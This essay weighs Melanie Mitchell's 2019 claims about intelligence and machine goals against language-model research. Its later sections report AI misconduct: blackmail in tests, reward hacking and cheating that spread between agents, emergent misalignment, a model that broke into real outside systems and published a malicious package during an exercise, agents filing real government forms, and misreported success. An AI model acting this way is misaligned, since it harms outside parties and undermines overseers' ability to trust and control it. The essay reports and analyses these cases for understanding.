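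Mitchell writes in her Yale Review essay that a language model has no body, no conception of itself as a self and no desires of its own. If she is right, these results count against claim 1, because abilities that people develop together with a self and with desires have appeared in machines without either. She replies that the models still lack general intelligence, however many abilities they have. She takes their inconsistency and bizarre mistakes as a sign that any internal models of the world they have are unlike ours.

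### Are the limitations humanlike?

Some of the limitations the op-ed mentioned have not carried over to language models. They do not sleep, and companies can run as many copies as their computers can support. A Live Science article, *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026), described how about 10,000 OpenAI agents took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. Credit for the method is in dispute, but no group of human mathematicians could have worked at that scale and speed.

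Human biases did carry over to language models, though not always in the same form. Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, gave 22 dilemmas to several models and to a representative sample of 285 Americans. People tend to judge a harmful action more severely than an equally harmful failure to act, and the models showed this bias more strongly than the people. A second experiment, with 474 people, varied the wording of the question. Most models, unlike the human participants, leaned towards answering "no", so their advice could reverse when the question was turned round. Comparing models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into a chatbot, suggested that both biases came mainly from that stage.

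Other experiments found errors that few people would make. Researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to school mathematics problems. In an example that Mitchell's Yale Review essay quotes, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but a solver who subtracts the five small kiwis gets 185. Every model did worse with such details, by as much as 65%. The models dated from 2024 or earlier, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about current ones.

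Mitchell's own group tested whether language models reach right answers for the wrong reasons. She describes the experiment in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, her account of a talk at the NeurIPS conference in December 2025. The group gave people and three leading models puzzles in which coloured grids change according to a hidden rule, each built around a simple concept such as horizontal and vertical. The solver had to produce the next grid and state the rule. When people got the grid right, they stated the intended rule about 90% of the time, compared with about 70% for the models. The models received the colours as numbers that were meant to be arbitrary, but one model, Gemini, based a rule on their numerical properties.

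In the same talk, Mitchell attributed some of these oddities to the models' training. A study found that GPT-4 made more errors when the correct answer was an unlikely piece of text than when an equivalent task had a more likely answer. Mitchell compared such traces of training to biases that people retain from early evolution.

The comparison supports a modest version of claim 4, that how any mind learns will affect how it thinks. But Mitchell suggested something stronger in 2019, that the supposed defects of human thinking may be what makes us general thinkers. Supporting that would require showing that removing a bias makes a system less general. Cheung, Maier and Lieder's results suggest otherwise, since the models apparently acquired their biases late in training, after they had learned most of what they knew.

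### Adding 36 and 59

Claim 4 relied on Hofstadter's guess that a thinking computer might not add fast, because it would lack access to its own arithmetic circuits. An Anthropic study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025), comes close to testing this. It traced the patterns of activity inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, as the model added 36 and 59.

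The network used two paths in parallel. One estimated the sum, adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get about 92. The other worked out only the final digit, which is 5 when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9. Together these give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5. The same digit-adding patterns also became active in text that contained no explicit sum, for example where the network had to predict the year of a journal from its volume number.

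When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to make 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. The network had not used this method. Claude had learned to explain addition from human explanations, and had separately learned to add as training adjusted its connections.

Hofstadter was right that such a mind would lack direct access to its hardware's arithmetic. The chips that run Claude do an enormous number of exact calculations every second, but the network can't simply use them to add 36 and 59 directly. It has to add by a roundabout method of its own, and Claude's explanations of how it adds don't describe that method either. But Hofstadter also thought that such a mind would have to add slowly, as we do, whereas Claude produces 95 in a single pass through the network.

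This roundabout way of adding becomes unreliable with long numbers, but a model can instead call a calculator or write a line of code. Another program runs the code on the computer's ordinary arithmetic circuits and returns the result as text. The model still has no access to the circuits it runs on, but it doesn't need that access to add long numbers. So even if claim 4 is true of a network on its own, it may be false of a network with tools, and a machine that people had reason to fear would have tools.

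Hofstadter has since lost confidence in the picture of the mind behind his guess. At the 2014 Google meeting he said that he was "terrified" by the progress of AI and had been "dead wrong" about chess. At the time he still did not expect full human intelligence to emerge from anything much simpler in design than a brain. In a podcast interview in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, he said some of his core beliefs were collapsing and that he feared AI would soon eclipse humanity. It had never occurred to him that deep thinking could come from a network in which signals travel in only one direction. He was still critical of the technology, and attacked GPT-4's prose in The Atlantic that summer. His change of mind does not prove anything about machines, but the op-ed relied on an intuition he no longer trusted.

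### Alien intelligence

Mitchell now often discusses AI as an "alien intelligence", a phrase she borrows from other researchers. Her argument in the NeurIPS talk draws on the methods of psychologists who study babies and animals. They cannot assume that their subjects think as adult humans do, so they design experiments to rule out other explanations. Her favourite example is Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans had been reading people's expressions, since the horse failed when he could not see the questioner's face or when the questioner did not know the answer.

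Mitchell thinks AI researchers run such controls too rarely. She told Quanta Magazine about a system that answered questions about scientific diagrams well. It could still answer when the testers removed the diagrams, because the wording of the questions contained clues.

The word "alien" is hard to reconcile with the op-ed. In 2019 Mitchell argued that general intelligence comes with humanlike emotions, values and limitations, which is false if an intelligence can be both alien and general. She can keep that claim only if "alien intelligence" means something short of general intelligence. She leans toward that reading in her Yale Review essay, where she takes seriously the idea that language models are less like individual minds than like libraries, markets or the printing press, technologies that give people access to what others have learned.

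She has also become less sure of what intelligence requires. In a March interview, *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human* (Riley, 2026), she said she was "agnostic" about whether intelligence needs a body, though she thought having one certainly makes learning more efficient. This is a much weaker claim, and language models fit it well. They learned from far more words than any child will ever hear, so an inefficient learner may be able to make up for a missing body with more data.

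She also told Riley that human generality comes more from our social embedding than from our individual intelligence, and that she did not think language models yet had the world models needed to deal with novelty. The first point may help her opponents more than it helps her. A system that has absorbed much of what people have written, and that talks with enormous numbers of them, is to some extent embedded in society, even if it doesn't take part as a person does.

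### Can an uneven intelligence be general?

Mitchell's best defence of claim 1 is that today's systems are not general, so they cannot show that general intelligence is possible without humanlike qualities. Mitchell calls language models' intelligence "jagged" because their skill at one task, unlike a person's, is not a fair guide to their skill at similar tasks. Even Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in late 2025 that these models "generalize dramatically worse than people". According to this defence, the models' abilities are uneven because they lack a body, drives and concern for consequences.

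In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) doubt that uneven abilities show a lack of general intelligence. They take general intelligence to be the ability to achieve a wide range of goals in a wide range of environments. There is no neutral way to weigh all the possible goals and environments on a single scale. Humans are uneven too. We learn languages easily but struggle to hold more than a few things in mind and cannot calculate a hundred digits of pi in our heads. We count our own pattern as general because it is familiar. They conclude that even a very capable AI may fail at tasks that seem obvious to us, and that such errors alone do not show that it lacks outstanding general intelligence.

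Their argument also limits what the other side can claim. If there is no single scale of intelligence, then brilliance at mathematics does not guarantee broad ability, and an AI that proves a famous conjecture is not necessarily closer to superintelligence. But Mitchell cannot infer a lack of generality from strange mistakes alone. She needs to show that the failures are broad enough to stop a system from pursuing many kinds of goals.

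Researchers could test this defence using her own principles for testing AI. They could change the details of a task in ways that would not trouble a person and see whether the models still succeed. They could also check whether the models find the intended rule as often as people do. If models came to match people on such tests, across many kinds of unfamiliar work and without bodies or humanlike drives, claim 1 would be very hard to maintain. If the models' odd failures persisted over many generations while scores on standard tests rose, her case would be stronger.

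The evidence so far is mixed, and some of it goes out of date quickly. In 2024 no program in a public contest on abstract grid puzzles reached the 84% needed to win a prize. Soon afterwards a preliminary version of OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on a similar set, at a cost of nearly $5,000 per puzzle. But in Mitchell's later experiment, which included o3, models often gave the wrong rule with a correct grid, a weakness that o3's earlier score did not show.

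The defence also raises a problem for the op-ed, in which Mitchell thought it implausible that a machine could be brilliant and still lack ordinary sense. Her account of jagged intelligence describes machines rather like that, which excel at advanced mathematics but stumble over elementary problems. She can deny that they are generally intelligent, but then the op-ed's reassurance does not apply to them, because it was about generally intelligent machines.

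## Have language models borne out the claims about machine goals?

The op-ed's other three claims are about machines' goals and government policy. Mitchell expected a machine to develop its objectives within human culture (claim 2), and expected common sense and values to temper how it pursued them (claim 3). She also thought that speculation about aligning superintelligent machines should not be a basis for policy until we understand intelligence better (claim 6).

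### Where a language model's goals come from

To predict human writing well, a language model must learn how different kinds of people think, so the first stage of its training gives it attitudes as well as facts. At this stage it can continue a passage in the voice of a nurse or a swindler. Post-training then uses example answers, ratings and rewards to make one kind of character much more likely than the others.

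The first stage resembles the cultural upbringing Mitchell had in mind, but models can also learn harmful behavior from culture. A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes earlier tests in which leading models took harmful actions in scenarios involving blackmail and corporate espionage. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reported that the company later traced Claude's blackmail to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". The company said that newer models no longer behave this way. Mitchell told Riley in March 2026 that science fiction has primed us all to take extreme AI scenarios more seriously than we perhaps should, and it seems to have influenced the models too.

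Designers have more say in post-training. Anthropic trains Claude towards a written description of its intended character, called a constitution. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the constitution's request that Claude behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested, since it is "prudent to behave as if the consequences may be real".

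This is closer to Russell's picture of goals that people supply, but it matches only loosely. No program maximizes a constitution the way a route-finder minimizes exactly the quantity its designers chose. Training makes the described conduct more likely, and the company then has to test how much of it the model learned. Russell does not recommend installing values this way. In a passage of *Human Compatible* reprinted in Gardels's *Human-Compatible AI*, he calls "putting in values" exactly the mistake to avoid, because getting them right is so difficult and getting them wrong could be catastrophic. He therefore proposes that machines learn people's preferences instead.

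Russell's "standard model" still applies to another part of post-training, in which a model practises tasks and a program rewards it for the result. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026, describes Anthropic's search of its training records for episodes in which a model recognized a constraint and reasoned its way around it. An automated classifier flagged about 2% of episodes late in the training of Claude Mythos 5. In 42% of the flagged cases, the model reasoned that the tests would not check whether it had obeyed the constraint. The model was exploiting an omission in the reward, which is a small-scale version of the problem that worries Russell.

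So claim 2 is half right. The background values that shape a model's conduct do develop in training, and designers cannot simply install them. But anyone can now give a model a particular objective by typing it into a prompt, and the model may pursue it for a day or more. This is uncomfortable because people cannot easily give the model the restraint that should go with the objective.

### A narrow lesson with broad effects

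Jan Betley and colleagues showed in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) how poorly designers may control those background values. They further trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole without mentioning it. They then asked the model about other subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, including dangerous advice and claims that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to these questions.

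The effect depended on the apparent reason for writing the insecure code. In a control experiment, the assistant wrote the same code, but the user had asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. Training on these examples produced almost no misaligned answers. A plausible explanation is that the first model had learned to be the sort of character who would betray a user.

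Later work found that cheating, a more ordinary fault, can lead to other bad behaviour in a similar way. Researchers call it "reward hacking" when a model earns credit by exploiting flaws in the check instead of doing the task. IBTimes UK's *Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward* described a November 2025 Anthropic paper about an experimental model that practised in real coding environments. The model later hid its intentions, cooperated with malicious actors and sabotaged safety tools, although nobody had trained or told it to do so.

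These results give Mitchell some support. She wrote that the qualities of a mind are hard to separate, and here training a model on code changed what it said about humanity. That would be surprising if a machine's goals were a separate part that engineers could replace without affecting the rest.

But the models remained competent enough to do harm after their conduct worsened. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of an attack that OpenAI agents had made in July 2026 on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. None of the eight production models it tested carried out the simulated attack. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to cheat carried it out in 38% of runs. Anthropic made the steps easy because it was testing willingness more than skill, but the model still had to work through all of them.

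The experiments therefore suggest that a model's values are linked to one another, but Claim 3 requires them to be linked to ability, so that a machine could not become brilliant without also becoming decent. The evidence points against that link.

Models can also pick up bad conduct from each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When the agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. These agents also cheated more on a new problem with no teammates' work to look at (70%, compared with 32% of agents that had not seen an accepted cheat). Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. Mitchell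 traces much of people's good sense to life in groups, but in these experiments working in a group led agents to cheat more.

### The model that kept going

The four incidents in Anthropic's September assessment are the most detailed evidence on claim 3. In each, a Claude model broke into real outside systems during a cybersecurity exercise. The model's task was to find a secret piece of text on a fictional target's system. It was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In the worst incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, probably all run by security firms that inspect new packages. The model then used credentials leaked by one firm's system to enter that firm's live database.

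Throughout the incident, Mythos 5 generally described its surroundings as a simulation. To find out whether it could have recognized that the system was real, Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence on its own. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly recognized such signs in only about 1% of its steps.

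The researchers also replayed the moment when the model was about to commit to its plan, adding stronger signs that the target was real. The model acknowledged that the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from 11%, but it still went ahead about as often, roughly 45% of the time. In other tests, when the model admitted some chance of real harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. It took back the admission in 56% of these cases and stopped or scaled down its actions in 7%.

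Mythos 5 reasoned its way to the convenient belief that there were no victims, as people also do. This does not quite fit any of the three versions of the climate-control story. Mythos 5 was not simply ignorant, because it could read the evidence well enough when it had no task to finish, and it did not openly decide that the victims did not matter. Humanlike biases were part of Mitchell's reassurance in claim 4, but in this case something very like a human bias interfered with common sense, on which the rest of her reassurance depends.

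Common sense did restrain Mythos 5 somewhat, and "temper" may be a fair word for the effect. When a line in the computer's output clearly identified the target as a live machine on the public internet, the model never went ahead by its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped it 90% of the time if the reminder came immediately before its next step, but only 40% of the time with three steps in between.

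The other models went wrong in different ways. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that it had reached a real company's system and assumed it had permission. Every time researchers asked who had authorized this, it admitted that it had no permission. An internal research model stopped when it realized that its surroundings were real, but in most replays it kept attacking. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 damaged its target, repeatedly tried to abandon the impossible task, and then broke into someone else's machine.

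Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes more ordinary lapses. Claude had submitted sensitive forms on real websites, some of them belonging to US government agencies, and worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. Cross (2026) reported in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* that agents sent the State Department 20 incomplete visa applications after practice environments failed to load. Another case involved an invented tip to the police, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than in the earlier incidents, but few people would need to be told not to practise filling in forms on a live government site.

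### Do stronger models cheat less?

If good sense comes with general intelligence, more capable models should behave better. The security startup Gray Swan published some evidence on this in December 2026 in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which records how often 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. In one example from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

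OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, the lowest rate. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash, from its smaller and cheaper line, cheated in 62.8%. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, which make the strongest public models. Mitchell could reasonably take this as evidence for her view.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that every model it examined in its cybersecurity tests tried to cheat at least some of the time, and that the rate did not clearly rise or fall with capability. AISI concluded that training strongly affects how often a model cheats. When testers asked the models about what they had done, the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. In some runs, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then did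 it anyway, which is a minor but clear case of factual common sense without normative common sense.

Anthropic's comparison of its models also suggests that training matters more than ability. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, designed to provoke bad behaviour, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 33%, Claude Opus 5 in 31% and Claude Sonnet 5, a smaller model, in 12%.

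Anthropic could not find a single cause for Mythos 5's conduct, but it identified a decision that probably contributed. It had trained two versions of the model, one of which practised on early versions of exercises that taught it to respect boundaries. For example, an exercise might set an impossible task and reward the model only for accepting failure. Anthropic suspected that the exercises made the model lazy, and its employees found the version trained without them much more usable, so it released that version. It now considers this a mistake. In a later experiment, researchers took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training and gave it more exercises of this kind. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where 1 is best, this copy averaged about 2.8 and the released model about 4.1. Both came from the same partly trained model, so a difference in intelligence is unlikely to explain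 the gap.

Gray Swan's ranking cannot settle the question, because the companies with the strongest models may also work hardest at training them not to cheat. To separate the effect of ability from that of training, researchers would need to compare models of very different ability that were given the same training in conduct.

Test results may also be a poor guide to ordinary use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' behaviour in OpenAI's safety tests with comparable decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's true purpose and telling it a false one shifted its performance substantially in opposite directions. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 coding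 sessions from real use and found severe misrepresentation of success in around 2% and severe evasion of monitoring in a similar share. These rates are low, but people now run so many coding sessions that they would still mean a large number of cases.

### No hostility needed

None of this shows that a model has a lasting aim hostile to people. In its four incidents, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempt to conceal what had happened. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue of cases from several sources, includes 25 with both overreach and deception. No agent in those 25 cases took effective steps to disable monitoring or erase the evidence.

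Other cases are more troubling. Stokel-Walker reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that agents took unauthorized actions online during a separate UK evaluation. The post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes models acting against a user's instructions from a motivation of their own, such as protecting another model. These are still brief episodes within particular tasks, and they do not show an aim that persists across tasks.

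Russell's argument never required a hostile machine, however, since his climate-control machine was only doing its job. Anthropic counts it in the models' favour that they never deviated from trying to solve the exercise, which is fair for systems with limited power. But in a machine as powerful as the one Russell describes, the same narrow focus on the task would be the danger.

### Rules about conduct

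By the end of 2025, some official rules covered loss of control over AI. The European Union's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published that July, commits makers of the most advanced models to assess four risks, including the risk that people might lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. California's SB 53, signed in September, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including a model evading the control of its developer or user. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December.

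Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* that members of Congress called for urgent action after the 2026 attack on Hugging Face. The White House also announced a framework for evaluating the most advanced models but did not release it publicly. Cross reported that in October a new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told AI companies to disclose unauthorized agent behaviour immediately.

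Mitchell had complained to Riley that many people describe AI systems as sentient, devious and "scheming", and that politicians "are kind of believing them and making policy around that". She has a point about the language. In July, Anthropic said that Claude had attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. By September, the company regretted making such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude had written. Gray Swan classes its cheating results as "loss of control", one of its four catastrophic risks, but that term is too strong for deleting a file.

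But a rule can cover what a system does without addressing its inner life. If a company's software enters another firm's database without permission, that firm has an interest in knowing, whether or not the software was scheming. AISI uses "cheating" this way, without necessarily implying an intent to deceive. The European definition of loss of control likewise refers to what people can still do to a model rather than to its goals. Mitchell's complaint applies more to SB 53, because one kind of incident it covers is a model using "deceptive techniques" against its developer, and somebody has to decide what counts as deception. Even so, investigators can compare what a model reported with what it did.

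Read strictly, claim 6 still holds, because it was about superintelligent machines and most of these rules deal with models that companies have built or are building. Anthropic's argument for a coordinated slowing of AI development relies partly on the forecast that the same faults will do more damage in more capable systems. Mitchell can still ask how anyone knows that, but the forecast is now based on faults that researchers have observed and measured. Waiting for a theory of intelligence, as the op-ed proposes, would leave those faults unregulated in the meantime.

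Mitchell has her own reason to want some rules of this kind. In the same interview with Riley, she praised the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who worried decades ago that people would trust AI systems too much and hand them control in very harmful ways. Requiring companies to remain able to stop their agents would help with that problem as well as Russell's.
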